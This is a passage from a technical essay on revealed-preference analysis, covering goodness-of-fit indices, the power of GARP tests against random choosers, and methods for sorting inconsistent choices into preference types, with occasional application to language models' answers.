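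In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each make ten purchases, and each has the same two possible preferences. Alice follows one of them nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates. In both records, the conflicting purchases cost 1 each, when the alternatives would have cost 0.8 and 0.6. Alice and Bob both have a CCEI of 0.8, and the worst loop in each record has a money pump index of 30%. The Houtman–Maks index separates them, because one utility function can explain nine of Alice's purchases but only five of Bob's. But a low score alone would not show that Bob has a second preference, because the index does not check whether the five discarded purchases are consistent with each other.

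### Why no index is perfect

Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index for purchases can be both accurate and continuous, though both properties seem essential. An index is accurate if it gives a perfect score exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function explains the purchases. It is continuous if small changes in the purchases change the score only slightly.

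Their proof uses a shopper who buys (4, 4) for 12 when (2, 5) would have cost 9. At other prices, she buys (2, 5) for 12 when (4, 4) would also have cost 12. These purchases violate GARP. But if she had first bought (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4), that bundle would have cost 12.03 on the second occasion, slightly more than she spent, and there would be no violation. Even smaller changes of this kind, however tiny, also remove the violation. A continuous index must therefore give the original purchases a perfect score, although no such utility function explains them.

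The CCEI is continuous and gives these purchases a score of 1. The Houtman–Maks index is accurate and discards one of the two purchases, but the tiny change makes it jump to a perfect score. The same change makes the money pump index fall from 12.5% to zero. For tests of language models, Andrews suggests drawing the prices at random from a continuous range. Exact ties then have probability zero, so a CCEI of 1 means that the choices satisfy GARP. Near-ties can still occur, and Chen and colleagues warn that if many records lie close to a tie, a study's results may depend on which index it uses.

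Accuracy and continuity don't conflict when a model picks from a finite list, because the choice can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. Chen and colleagues note that the Swaps index is accurate for such choices but not for purchases.

An index can also fail to identify a best-fitting utility function. Of the five indices that Chen and colleagues examine, only Houtman–Maks always has a function that achieves the best score. With the others, there may be functions that fit better and better without any that fits best. Chen and colleagues suggest concluding that a consumer prefers one bundle to another only if every utility function that fits well enough ranks it higher. They used this rule to estimate how much compensation American households would need for drinking 25% less soda, and got broadly similar results with the CCEI, a variant of the CCEI and the Houtman–Maks index.

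### How often a random chooser passes

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a revealed-preference test by how often random choices fail it. He generated these choices by picking a point on each budget line, with every point equally likely.

The budget lines in purchases A and B cross at (3, 3). A violation requires the bundle chosen from each line to be affordable on the other budget, and only a third of each line is. A random chooser therefore violates GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is the test's power, and passes about 89% of the time. Adding the budget from purchase C doesn't increase the power. That budget was only 4, and any bundle on the other two lines would have cost at least 4.5 at C's prices, so no choice from C can complete a loop. More choices give a test more power only if their menus overlap in a way that makes new violations possible.

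Adding goods can also reduce the test's power. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of random choices that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A loop requires at least one bundle to be weighted heavily towards goods that were cheap at another purchase's prices, which is rare when random spending is spread over many goods. In their simulations, which used price variation similar to that in American grocery data, more than 90% of random records with ten purchases passed once there were nine goods. Even with 50 purchases, 95% passed at 20 goods.

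One way to allow for this is to subtract the random pass rate from the actual one. Beatty and Crawford call the difference predictive success. If 90% of people passed the test on budgets A and B, predictive success would be only about one percentage point.

A test should detect other departures from utility maximisation besides random choice. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) prove that some number of purchases is enough to detect any consumer whose behaviour is at least a given distance from utility maximisation. The proof assumes that the budgets are random and that the consumer's purchases change smoothly with prices and income, with a known limit on how fast. This method has no obvious counterpart for a list of moral dilemmas, where there is no price to vary smoothly. For most language-model tests, the practical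 standard is the random benchmark, which is the result the test gives when every answer is drawn at random from the same menus.

### Comparing a score with reshuffled choices

A CCEI also needs a benchmark, and the usual cut-offs are largely arbitrary. Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) replace the fixed cut-off with a statistical test. They assume that the consumer chooses at random, and reject this assumption only if her CCEI is unusually high.

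Their test keeps each budget fixed and reshuffles the proportions in which the consumer combined the goods. If she chose those proportions without regard to prices, every reshuffled record was as likely as the real one. The p-value is the share of reshuffled records with a CCEI at least as high as hers. In one of their examples, nine purchases have a CCEI of 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orderings score at least as high. This rejects random choice at the 5% level but not the 1% level.

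Purchases A and B have only two possible orders. In the reshuffled order, the shopper buys (6, 1.5) at A's prices and (1.5, 6) at B's. She could not have afforded either bundle when she bought the other, so the CCEI is 1. Both orders score at least 2/3, so the p-value is 1 and her purchases give no evidence against random choice.

High scores can be weak evidence too. Cherchye and colleagues applied the test to the same 494 households and found an average CCEI of 0.95, but could reject random choice at the 1% level for only 10% of them. They could reject it for 72% of participants in a laboratory experiment where each person made 50 choices about dividing money with one other person. They then tested the households against a stricter model, in which utility increases by a constant amount with each unit of money left over. The median score fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the share of households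 for which they could reject random choice rose from 10% to 24%, because random choices fit the stricter model much worse.

A chooser can have preferences and still fail this test. Cherchye and colleagues describe a household in which one person always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, the other always does the reverse, and chance decides who shops each week. Both people have coherent preferences, but the household's purchases count as random because their proportions don't depend on prices. A language model that switched at random between two such preferences would also fail.

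Seror used a close variant of this test on language models, randomising choices within the menus each model saw. If a model passes, purely random choice is an unlikely explanation for its answers.

### Why small samples of pairs pass too easily

If one utility function explains a set of choices, it also explains every subset of them. Dropping choices can remove cycles but can't create them, so a smaller sample is always at least as likely to pass. This matters for any method that tests small samples of a model's choices.

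A model that answers by coin flip would pass about 98% of the time when tested on a random sample of 20 of the 1,225 pairs among 50 items. A sample can fail only if some of its pairs form a closed loop. The smallest loops are triangles, such as A–B, B–C and A–C, and a sample contains on average only 0.07 of the 19,600 possible triangles. Coin flips produce a cycle in a triangle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. Triangles therefore cause about 1.8% of samples to fail, and longer loops raise the total to about 2.4%.

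Random answers are much less likely to pass when we sample items instead of pairs. A sample of 7 of the 50 items, with all 21 pairs among them, has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers. Each pattern without cycles corresponds to exactly one ranking, and 7 items have 7! = 5,040 rankings, so random answers pass with probability 7!/2²¹, or 0.24%. They are about 400 times as likely to pass on the earlier sample of pairs, which is almost the same size.

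The test must also pass choosers who do have a ranking. The model in the earlier example has one ranking and makes independent errors one time in ten. It passes if its answers fit any ranking, even one that differs from its own. Its answers match a particular ranking that differs from its own on k of the 21 pairs with probability 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²¹⁻ᵏ, and summing over all 5,040 rankings gives a 22% chance of passing. The table gives both probabilities for other numbers of items.

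| Items | Pairs among them | Random answers pass | One ranking with 10% errors passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 91% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% | 55% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.24% | 22% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00001% | 2.5% |

With 20 pairs drawn at random from 50 items, this model would pass about 99% of the time and coin flips would pass 98% of the time, so the result would be almost no help in telling which kind of chooser produced the answers. When the test uses every pair from a set of 7 items, the model passes about 90 times as often as coin flips. That ratio grows with larger sets, but at 10 items the model passes only one sample in forty, even though it has a ranking. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer reduces errors, so a study can use larger sets, but it can also hide a less common ranking.

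## How are inconsistent choices sorted into the fewest consistent types?

When no single utility function explains a set of choices, the Houtman–Maks index discards the choices that don't fit. Another approach is to keep every choice and find the smallest number of utility functions that together explain them all. Crawford and Pendakur did this with the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. Each household contributed one observation, which recorded how much it bought of each of six kinds of milk over a month and the prices it faced. One observation cannot violate GARP by itself, so every conflict in the data is between households. No single utility function could explain more than about two thirds of the observations, but four or five were enough to explain all of them.

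The result is "four or five" types because the method finds upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of types, but not always the exact minimum. If the households can be sorted into consistent groups, the number of groups is an upper bound. Conflicts between households give a lower bound. If four households each contradict the other three, no two of them can share a utility function, so there must be at least four types.

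Sorting 500 households into four or five types is evidence of similar tastes only if random purchases from the same budgets would have needed more types. If all the households had faced the same relative prices, for example, the smaller budgets would have fitted entirely inside the larger ones, so no purchases could have conflicted, and one utility function could have explained them all.

### Sorting as a colouring problem

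Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, showed that part of this search is a graph-colouring problem. Each household is a point, and a line joins any two households whose purchases directly contradict each other. The task is to colour the points, using as few colours as possible, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Households with the same colour have no direct conflicts, so the smallest number of colours is the smallest number of groups that removes every two-way conflict. For purchases A, B and C, the only line joins A and B, so two colours are enough.

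With two goods, this number equals the minimum number of types, because any violation of GARP then includes a direct contradiction. With more goods, it is only a lower bound. In the earlier example with three goods, the purchases form a loop with no direct contradictions, so the graph needs only one colour although the purchases need two types. Liang avoids this problem by also linking larger sets of choices that no single ranking can explain, and requiring each linked set to contain at least two colours. The minimum number of colours then equals the minimum number of types.

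Checking whether two colours are enough is easy when all conflicts are two-way. The method colours one point red, everything it conflicts with blue, everything those points conflict with red, and so on, starting again from another point if any remain uncoloured. Two colours are enough unless two conflicting points end up the same colour. For three or more colours, no known method is fast on every graph.

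The largest group of units that all conflict with each other gives a lower bound on the number of types, but the minimum can be higher. Suppose five runs of a language model form a ring, in which each run contradicts only the two runs next to it. No three runs all contradict each other, so the lower bound is two. But two types would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of runs, so the minimum is three.

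### Two sorting procedures

One practical procedure removes the largest consistent group again and again:

1. Find the largest set of units whose pooled choices satisfy GARP.
2. Make that set a type and remove its units from the list.
3. Repeat with the remaining units until none are left.

Another procedure places units one at a time in the first group that fits:

1. Put the units in some order and start a group with the first one.
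2. Pool the next unit's choices with those of the first group. If they satisfy GARP, add the unit to that group. Otherwise try the second group, and so on.
3. If the unit fits in no existing group, start a new one.
4. Continue until every unit has a group.

The check in step 2 has to pool the whole group's choices, because comparing the new unit with each member separately would miss a loop that runs through several members.

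Neither procedure always finds the minimum. Suppose run 1 of a model contradicts runs 2, 3 and 4, run 2 also contradicts runs 5 and 6, and there are no other conflicts. The largest consistent group is runs 3, 4, 5 and 6. Removing it leaves runs 1 and 2, which contradict each other, so the first procedure finds three types. But two are enough, because runs 1, 5 and 6 are consistent with each other, and so are runs 2, 3 and 4.

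Placing the same runs one at a time in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 gives these two types. Run 2 starts a second group because it contradicts run 1, runs 3 and 4 join run 2, and runs 5 and 6 join run 1. If the order is 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, 6 instead, runs 3 and 5 go together, and run 1 starts a second group because it contradicts run 3. Run 2 then starts a third group because it contradicts run 5 in the first and run 1 in the second.

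At least one order of the units produces the fewest possible groups. If we knew the smallest partition, we could list the units type by type, and the procedure would never need more groups than that partition has. Since we don't know it, we can try many random orders and keep the result with the fewest groups. This is usually practical because each step requires only a fast GARP check. The first procedure is slower because finding the largest consistent set is the same hard problem as computing the Houtman–Maks index.

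Both procedures assume that each unit is consistent by itself, so a run that contains a cycle cannot belong to any type, even as its only member. For purchases, a researcher can loosen the test by shrinking the budgets, as the CCEI does. Pairwise answers have no budgets to shrink, so the researcher has to remove some answers or leave out the run.

### Why the smallest partition need not be unique

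Suppose three different people made purchases A, B and C. The minimum number of types is two, but C can join either A or B. The placement procedure puts C with whichever of the two it starts with, although both groupings fit the data equally well.

Whether C is grouped with A or with B affects what we would conclude about the person who bought C. The person who bought A could have afforded B, so any utility function that fits A and C ranks bundle A above bundle B. Any utility function that fits B and C ranks B above A. But the person who bought C could afford neither A nor B, so that choice doesn't show which of the two they prefer. A researcher who reports a single partition would be attributing to this person a preference that comes only from the order of the list. Seror's subsampling method deals with this by averaging over many partitions.

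The number of types also doesn't show how much the types disagree. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, notes that methods of this kind find only the least variation in preferences that could explain the choices. Surana instead finds the smallest and largest number of pairs of bundles that two people could rank in opposite orders, given their purchases. The people who bought A and B must disagree about those two bundles, but they could also disagree about either or both of the other two pairs. The people who bought A and C could agree on every pair or disagree on every pair, so putting them in the same type means only that they could agree.

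To measure how well an observed characteristic separates the types, Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer, in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity*, propose splitting the sample by that characteristic, adding up the minimum number of types in each part, and dividing the sum by the minimum for the whole sample. In their example, the whole sample needs two types because men and women have different preferences. Men and women need one type each, so the ratio for gender is 2/2 = 1, the lowest possible. All the women are students, while some of the men have jobs and others don't. Splitting the sample by employment makes three groups that need one type each, so the ratio is 3/2. Gender therefore describes the types better. The same calculation could test whether the wording of a prompt separates the types found among a language model's runs.

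### Why the unit must be fixed in advance

These procedures assign each unit as a whole to one type. If each pairwise answer could be assigned separately, two types would always be enough, because every answer agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse. Fitting two types to separately assigned answers is therefore no evidence that the model has two preferences.

The researcher also needs to choose the units before looking at the answers. Otherwise, they could cut a run wherever a new answer conflicts with earlier ones, and each piece would be consistent only because of where they cut.

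Whole runs avoid this problem but have the opposite one. If every run answers every pair among the same items, two runs can share a type only if all their answers are identical, so even very similar rankings count as separate types. The model in the earlier example has one ranking of seven items and gets each answer wrong one time in ten. About 22% of its runs contain no cycle, and only half of those reproduce its actual ranking. The rest give other rankings, mostly with two neighbouring items swapped. Sorting the consistent runs would produce one large type and many small ones, even though the model has only one ranking.

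### How many rankings larger menus can require

Two rankings are not always enough when menus have more than two options. If a model chooses three times from a menu of A, B and C and picks a different option each time, each pick needs a different ranking. Kalai and colleagues proved that n − 1 rankings are enough for records with exactly one choice from every possible menu drawn from n options.

Let b be any option that the chooser does not pick from the full menu. Each of the other n − 1 options gets a ranking with that option first and b second. If the chooser picks an option other than b, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the chooser picks b, at least one option must be missing from the menu. The ranking with the missing option first explains this choice, because b is then the best option available.

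The diner who switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs are on the menu shows how artificial these rankings can be. With chicken as b, the proof gives the rankings steak–chicken–frog's legs and frog's legs–chicken–steak. The second explains why the diner orders chicken when the only alternative is steak, but it puts frog's legs first even if the diner never orders them. A more natural explanation also uses two rankings, one for when frog's legs are on the menu and one for when they are not, so counting rankings cannot distinguish the two explanations. Kalai and colleagues accept that the method is crude, and say that the natural explanation is appealing partly because it describes simply when each ranking applies.

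Choices that follow a simple rule can take many rankings to explain. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows one rule based on one ordering, but explaining those choices by maximisation takes log₂ n rankings (rounded up) for n slices, which is 7 for 100 slices. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale takes more than n − 6√n rankings for n candidates, or over 40 for 100 candidates. A high count therefore doesn't mean that the chooser has many conflicting preferences, because it may be following a rule other than picking the best option.

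Two motives can also produce a single ranking. Kalai and colleagues describe a person who picks the most moral option unless it requires too great a personal sacrifice, and otherwise picks the most selfish one. This person's choices typically take two rankings to explain. But if the person turns selfish only when no option is moral enough, one ranking explains all their choices. It lists the sufficiently moral options first, ordered by morality, then the rest, ordered by self-interest.

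### Two preferences, or one with errors?

Requiring the types to explain every choice turns errors into preferences, while allowing only one type turns preferences into errors. Liang proposes a rule between these extremes. For each number of rankings k, let ε(k) be the smallest number of choices that the best k rankings leave unexplained. The rule picks the k that minimises

k + λ × ε(k),

where λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Adding a ranking costs 1 and saves λ for each choice it newly explains, so it is worthwhile only if it explains more than 1/λ further choices.

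Liang applied the rule to the Danish milk data, using Crawford and Pendakur's approximate figures. The researcher sets 1/λ slightly above the number of errors they expect. The last column of the table shows the assumed error rates that lead to each number of types.

| Types | Purchases left unexplained | Purchases explained by the last type added | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 | over 20% |
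| 2 | 79 | 100 | 10.6% to 20% |
| 3 | 26 | 53 | 3.6% to 10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | under 1.6% |

If households make errors in about 5% of purchases, we should expect about 25 errors among the 500. The third type explains more purchases than that and the fourth explains fewer, so the rule gives three types. Liang concludes that the fourth and fifth types are better understood as errors. But we can't learn the error rate from the data, and someone who thought it was 15% would find only two types.

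The theory behind the rule assumes that the chooser has K rankings, where K doesn't depend on how many choices we observe. Menus are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For each menu, the chooser draws one of the K rankings, with probabilities that may depend on the menu, and picks that ranking's best option with probability at least 1 − p. The rankings must also disagree often enough in the choices we observe. Liang measures this by looking for groups of K choices in which every chosen option is different and was available on all K menus. No ranking can explain two choices in such a group, so the group needs K rankings. Let d be the number of non-overlapping groups like this in a long record without errors, divided by the number of choices. Since each group uses K choices, d is at most 1/K.

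Liang proves that if p is less than d × (1 − p)ᴷ, and 1/λ is between p times the number of choices and d × (1 − p)ᴷ times the number of choices, the probability that the rule finds K approaches 100% as the number of choices grows. The K true rankings explain every choice except possibly the errors, so another ranking would explain too few additional choices for the rule to add it. With fewer than K rankings, at least one choice in every error-free group is unexplained, and there are too many of these groups for the rule to treat all those unexplained choices as errors.

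The condition is demanding with many rankings. Even if the rankings disagree as often as possible, the error rate has to be below about 27% for two rankings and about 11% for five. The condition also excludes records in which one ranking never affects a choice, since no method could count that ranking.

In one of Liang's examples, diners choose among ten dishes. They prefer easy dishes when the menu lacks frog's legs and difficult ones when it includes them, but they occasionally make errors. The best single ranking explains 47% of the choices and the best two explain 93%. A third and fourth ranking add only about three percentage points each, which suggests two preferences with errors. For comparison, the table shows how much rankings would explain if the choices were random and every menu came up equally often.

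| Menus | Share of random choices explained by one ranking | By two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 50% | 100% |
| All menus of two or more from 3 options | 46% | 92% |
| All menus of two or more from 10 options | 22% | 44% |

A steep improvement from one ranking to two is good evidence of two preferences only when the menus are large. Liang's diners look very different from random choosers when there are ten dishes, but with only three options, random choices would produce nearly the same percentages as those diners.

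For pairwise answers, the rule yields at most two rankings, because a ranking and its reverse together account for every possible answer. It also can't distinguish a second preference from errors without an assumption about the error rate. Suppose a model uses one ranking for 70% of its answers and the reverse ranking for 30%, choosing between them at random for each answer. A model with only the first ranking that gets a random 30% of its answers wrong would give the same answers at the same rates, so more data would not help distinguish the two.

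Even when the number of rankings is right, the choices may not determine which rankings they are. Suppose a chooser's rankings are A-B-C and B-A-C. The rankings A-B-C and B-C-A would explain the same choices, because A-B-C already accounts for every choice of A. Liang proves that choices can never uniquely identify a set of three or more rankings, and can uniquely identify a pair only if the best option in each is the worst in the other.

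Recording the context of each choice can solve this problem. Liang considers data in which every choice is labeled with its context, such as the kind of financial decision it involved, and all choices from the same context follow the same ranking apart from errors. The rule then assigns rankings to contexts instead of to individual choices, and it can still assign one to a context that contains a few errors. With enough choices from every context and a low enough error rate, it recovers both the rankings and which contexts share them.

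## What does repeated subsampling add?

A single partition can depend on the order in which the units were listed. Seror therefore sorts the units many times and records how often each pair ends up together:

1. Draw N choices at random from each unit's record, with replacement, so the same choice can come up twice.
2. Sort the units into types using only the drawn choices.
3. For each pair of units, write down 1 if they share a type and 0 if they don't.
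4. Repeat this T times and average the results.

The average for a pair is its co-typing rate. Step 2 can use any procedure that produces consistent types. Seror mostly uses one that takes the units in a new random order on each draw and places each unit in the first group that fits.

Suppose three people made purchases A, B and C, one each, so only the order varies between draws. A and B contradict each other and never share a type. C always joins whichever of them comes earlier, which is A in half of the orders and B in the other half.

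| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two rates of 0.5 make it clear that the data don't settle where C belongs.

More draws make the rates more precise. With 500 draws, a rate near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.02. But the draws all reuse the same recorded choices, so a larger number of draws gives a better estimate of what the sorting procedure does with those choices. Adding draws provides no new information about the people who made them.

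### Why the rates define a distance

The matrix of co-typing rates is positive semi-definite. This means that if we give each unit any weight, positive or negative, multiply every entry by the weights of its two units, and add the results, the total is never negative.

In a single draw, an entry is 1 if the two units share a type and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a type contribute to the total. Each type contributes the square of the sum of its members' weights, which cannot be negative. The full matrix is an average over draws, so its total cannot be negative either.

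The proof requires no assumptions about preferences. *The Random Forest Kernel and creating other kernels for big data* (Davies and Ghahramani, 2014) proves the same result for any random way of dividing objects into groups. The matrix would have this property even if every choice were random, so the property is not evidence that the units have preferences.

Repeated subsampling lets us treat the units as points in space. The simplest distance between two units is the share of draws that put them in different types, which is one minus their co-typing rate. If a draw puts A and B in different types, C can't share a type with both, so the draw also separates C from at least one of them. The distance from A to B is therefore at most the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. For example, if A and C share a type in 90% of draws, and so do B and C, then A and B share a type in at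 least 80%.

Because the matrix of co-typing rates is positive semi-definite, it also defines a straight-line distance between units. Each unit can be represented by a vector of length 1, with the co-typing rate of two units equal to the inner product of their vectors. The squared distance between two units is therefore 2 × (1 − rate), which puts A and B √2 apart and C at distance 1 from each.

### When the eigenvectors recover the types

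An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per unit, that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is scaled. Seror first centres the matrix by removing the row and column averages, so that the eigenvectors describe differences between units. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues describe the biggest differences.

For the three buyers, the leading eigenvector gives 1 to A, −1 to B and 0 to C, with an eigenvalue of 1. The next gives 1 to A, 1 to B and −2 to C, with an eigenvalue of 1/3. The biggest difference is therefore between A and B, with C halfway between them. A single purchase that conflicts with neither of the others would end up halfway whatever the buyer's tastes were, so C's position doesn't mean that its buyer has intermediate tastes.

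Now suppose that a large population contains exactly two tastes. Let a be the co-typing rate between two units with the first taste, c the rate between two units with the second, and b the rate between units with different tastes. Seror proves that the leading eigenvector separates the two groups if and only if

(a + c)/2 > b.

With two tastes, units then get the same number if they share a taste and different numbers if they don't. K tastes require K − 1 eigenvectors. The general condition is that, for every set of weights on the tastes that add up to zero but are not all zero, the weighted total of the rates between tastes is strictly positive.

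This condition is weaker than it looks, because positive semi-definiteness almost guarantees it. Give a weight of 1 to n units with the first taste and −1 to n units with the second. The total is then

2n + n(n − 1)(a + c) − 2n²b,

which cannot be negative. Dividing by n² and letting n grow shows that a + c is at least 2b, so in a large population the condition can fail only if the two sides are exactly equal.

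The theorem's more demanding assumption is that the co-typing rate of two units depends, at least approximately, only on their tastes. This could fail, for example, if people with the same tastes faced very different budgets. Seror says explicitly that the sorting procedure doesn't guarantee it. If it fails, the matrix still has eigenvectors, but they need not correspond to types.

Seror checks the condition on 100 simulated consumers who divide their budgets between two goods. Each consumer always spends a fixed share on the first good, without error. There are five different shares, with 20 consumers at each. The table gives the average co-typing rates when each draw uses one purchase per consumer.

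| Share spent on first good | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.445 | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.458 | 0.374 |
| 35% | 0.505 | 0.622 | 0.645 | 0.578 | 0.458 |
| 50% | 0.506 | 0.645 | 0.696 | 0.631 | 0.505 |
| 65% | 0.458 | 0.578 | 0.631 | 0.592 | 0.495 |
| 80% | 0.374 | 0.458 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.445 |

Two consumers who both spend 20% on the first good share a type less often (0.445) than a consumer who spends 20% and one who spends 50% (0.506). Sharing a type more often therefore doesn't imply more similar tastes, because consumers with middling tastes fit into most groups, while those with extreme tastes fit into fewer.

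The condition still holds for this pair of tastes, since the average of 0.445 and 0.696 is 0.571, above 0.506. With five tastes there are four eigenvalues to check, and Seror finds that all are positive (0.098, 0.075, 0.0036 and 0.0014). The two large ones separate low spenders from high spenders and moderate tastes from extreme ones. Telling neighbouring tastes apart depends on the two small ones. Seror's bound on the share of misplaced units grows with the inverse square of the smallest eigenvalue, so recovering all five types could take far more than 100 consumers.

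### Does the gap measure hidden differences?

Seror compares each co-typing rate with the pair's pairwise compatibility, the probability that choices drawn from those two units alone satisfy GARP. Two units can share a type only if their pooled choices pass, so the co-typing rate cannot exceed the compatibility. Seror calls the difference the joint-rationality gap and interprets it as preference heterogeneity that pairwise tests do not detect.

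The earlier example with three goods, where the purchases form a loop but no two contradict each other, supports this interpretation. If three people each made one of those purchases, every pair of people has a compatibility of 1. The sorting procedure always puts the first two people together and the third alone, so each pair shares a type in only a third of the orders. This leaves each pair with a gap of 2/3, which comes entirely from the loop.

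But purchases A, B and C show that a gap can appear without any such conflict. A and C are fully compatible but share a type only half the time, so their gap is 0.5, as is the gap between B and C. A and B are the only pair that must come from different preferences, but their gap is zero because they always contradict each other, which makes their compatibility and co-typing rate both zero.

If we removed B from the population, A and C would always share a type, and the gap between them would disappear. If nine people made purchase B instead of one, C would join A only when A came before all nine, which happens in a tenth of the orders. The gap would then rise from 0.5 to 0.9, although neither A nor C had changed. Seror presents this dependence on the whole population as an advantage because it lets the method detect longer loops. It also means that we can't directly compare rates from two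 populations.

In the simulation, this effect produces an average gap of 0.44 between consumers with identical tastes, even though they never contradict each other. The average gap is 0.54 for consumers with the most different tastes. Seror calls the 0.44 a mechanical baseline and attributes it to the order of sorting, conflicts with third parties and limited overlap between budgets.

Seror also attributes "essentially all" of the separation between tastes to sorting, but this counts the baseline gap between compatibility and co-typing as separation. The co-typing rate falls by about 0.19, from 0.56 for identical tastes to 0.37 for the most different ones. Compatibility falls by almost 0.09 over the same range, so the gap grows by 0.10. Sorting the whole population therefore roughly doubles the signal from pairwise comparisons, which is useful but much less than the size of the gap suggests.

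A low co-typing rate is not evidence of structured preferences either. When Seror replaced the consumers with random choosers on the same budgets, the average rate was 0.43, compared with 0.52 for the rational consumers. The two distributions mostly overlap, with rates from 0.25 to 0.62 for the random choosers and from 0.25 to 0.80 for the rational consumers, so only rates above 0.62 distinguish them. Seror attributes those high rates to pairs with the same tastes, but in the table above, consumers with different tastes, who spend 35% and 50% on the first good, average 0.645.

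Biologists have had a similar problem with consensus clustering, which repeatedly resamples data, sorts it into clusters and checks which items stay together. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) tested the method on simulated data with no separate clusters, and it favoured ten clusters, the most they allowed. They therefore simulated many datasets without clusters and checked whether the real data gave more stable results. When they reanalysed seven published medical datasets, they found no significant evidence of clusters in two, one on lupus and one on breast cancer. The original studies of those two datasets had each reported seven subtypes using related methods.

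Co-typing rates need the same kind of reference, which is a random benchmark with the same number of units, sorted by the same procedure.

### How many choices to draw

The rates depend heavily on N, the number of choices per draw. The next table shows the average rates for the five simulated tastes. I calculated the rates for different tastes from the ratios that Seror reports.

| Choices per draw (N) | Same tastes | Different tastes |
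|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.002 |

With one choice each, two consumers are about as likely to share a type whether or not their tastes are identical. With 25 choices each, consumers with the same tastes nearly always share a type, and those with different tastes almost never do. This is because each extra choice can reveal a conflict between different tastes, while choices from the same utility function never conflict, however many are pooled. The rate for identical tastes falls before it rises, probably because small samples still allow groups with mixed tastes, and a consumer may not fit into such a group even if they match some of its members.

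Unlike these consumers, real choosers make errors. If a unit's drawn choices violate GARP by themselves, that unit cannot share a type with any other, and larger draws are more likely to contain such a violation. A large N can therefore separate units that have the same preference. Seror's remedies are to keep only draws in which each unit is consistent, or to loosen the test by shrinking the budgets.

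A large N can also make a continuous range of tastes look like many separate types. Seror simulated 100 consumers whose spending shares were spread evenly between 10% and 90%, so there were no distinct types. With one choice per draw, the average co-typing rate declined gradually from 0.55 for the most similar consumers to 0.28 for the least similar. With ten choices per draw, 67% of pairs had a rate below 0.1. A matrix of mostly tiny rates could therefore come from a few sharply different tastes, a continuous range of tastes, or one taste with many errors.

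### Grocery shoppers and lottery choices

Seror applied the method to 480 of the American households whose groceries Echenique and colleagues had studied. Each household has 26 months of purchases across 379 food categories. When each of 500 draws took one month per household, the average compatibility was 0.99 and the average co-typing rate was 0.37, a gap of 0.62. With five months per household, compatibility fell to 0.69 and co-typing to 0.04, a gap of 0.65.

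These households cannot all follow one utility function without error, since they would then always share a type. But a single GARP test on the pooled purchases would also show that. Seror notes that 0.62 is above the simulated baseline of 0.44, but the difference of 0.18 is not an estimate of how much tastes differ, because the baseline comes from 100 consumers with two goods and separately drawn prices. The average co-typing rate is also lower than the 0.43 of the simulated random choosers, but that comparison fails for the same reason.

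Small errors could account for much of the gap. When Seror shrank every budget by 5%, as in the CCEI, the average co-typing rate rose from 0.37 to 0.63. Compatibility hardly changed, so the allowance removed about 40% of the gap.

The leading eigenvector of the grocery matrix is almost perfectly correlated with each household's average co-typing rate, so it ranks households by how easily they fit with everyone else rather than dividing them into groups with different tastes. The simulated consumers with middling tastes also fitted more easily, but a household could rank low because its tastes are unusual or because its purchases are erratic.

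Seror then tested whether family size, income, age or education was related to the rates, by comparing pairs of households that match on a characteristic with pairs that don't. A test that treats the draws as the sample is misleading, because enough draws make even a tiny difference significant. In the simulations, such a test often gave significant results even for a characteristic unrelated to tastes. Seror therefore relies on a permutation test, which keeps the matrix fixed and shuffles the characteristic among the households. Family size, income and age were significant in this test. But when Seror shuffled each characteristic only among households that were alike on the other three, none remained significant after a correction for testing twelve categories.

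The lottery data come from 686 people who made 10,243 choices between pairs of gambles, about 15 each. A group is consistent if its choices form no cycle, even after assuming that everyone prefers a clearly better gamble to a worse one. With one choice per person, the average compatibility was 0.96 and the average co-typing rate was 0.58. The co-typing rate fell to 0.09 with five choices per person and 0.02 with ten.

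For the lotteries, Seror reports that the gap grew from 0.38 to 0.87 and then 0.94, but all three figures use the compatibility for one choice per person. Compatibility would also fall with more choices, as it did for the groceries. The grocery gap barely grew when both measures used five months. The lottery figures therefore exaggerate how much the gap increases.

The ratio of the two largest eigenvalues fell from 4.1 with one choice to 1.2 with ten. Seror considers this consistent with distinct types becoming easier to distinguish, but does not claim to have identified types of risk preference. However, we would also expect this if almost nobody shared a type with anyone else. The matrix would then have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and after centring, its largest eigenvalues would all be equal. The lottery matrix is close to this, with an average rate of 0.02.

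### How much depends on the sorting rule

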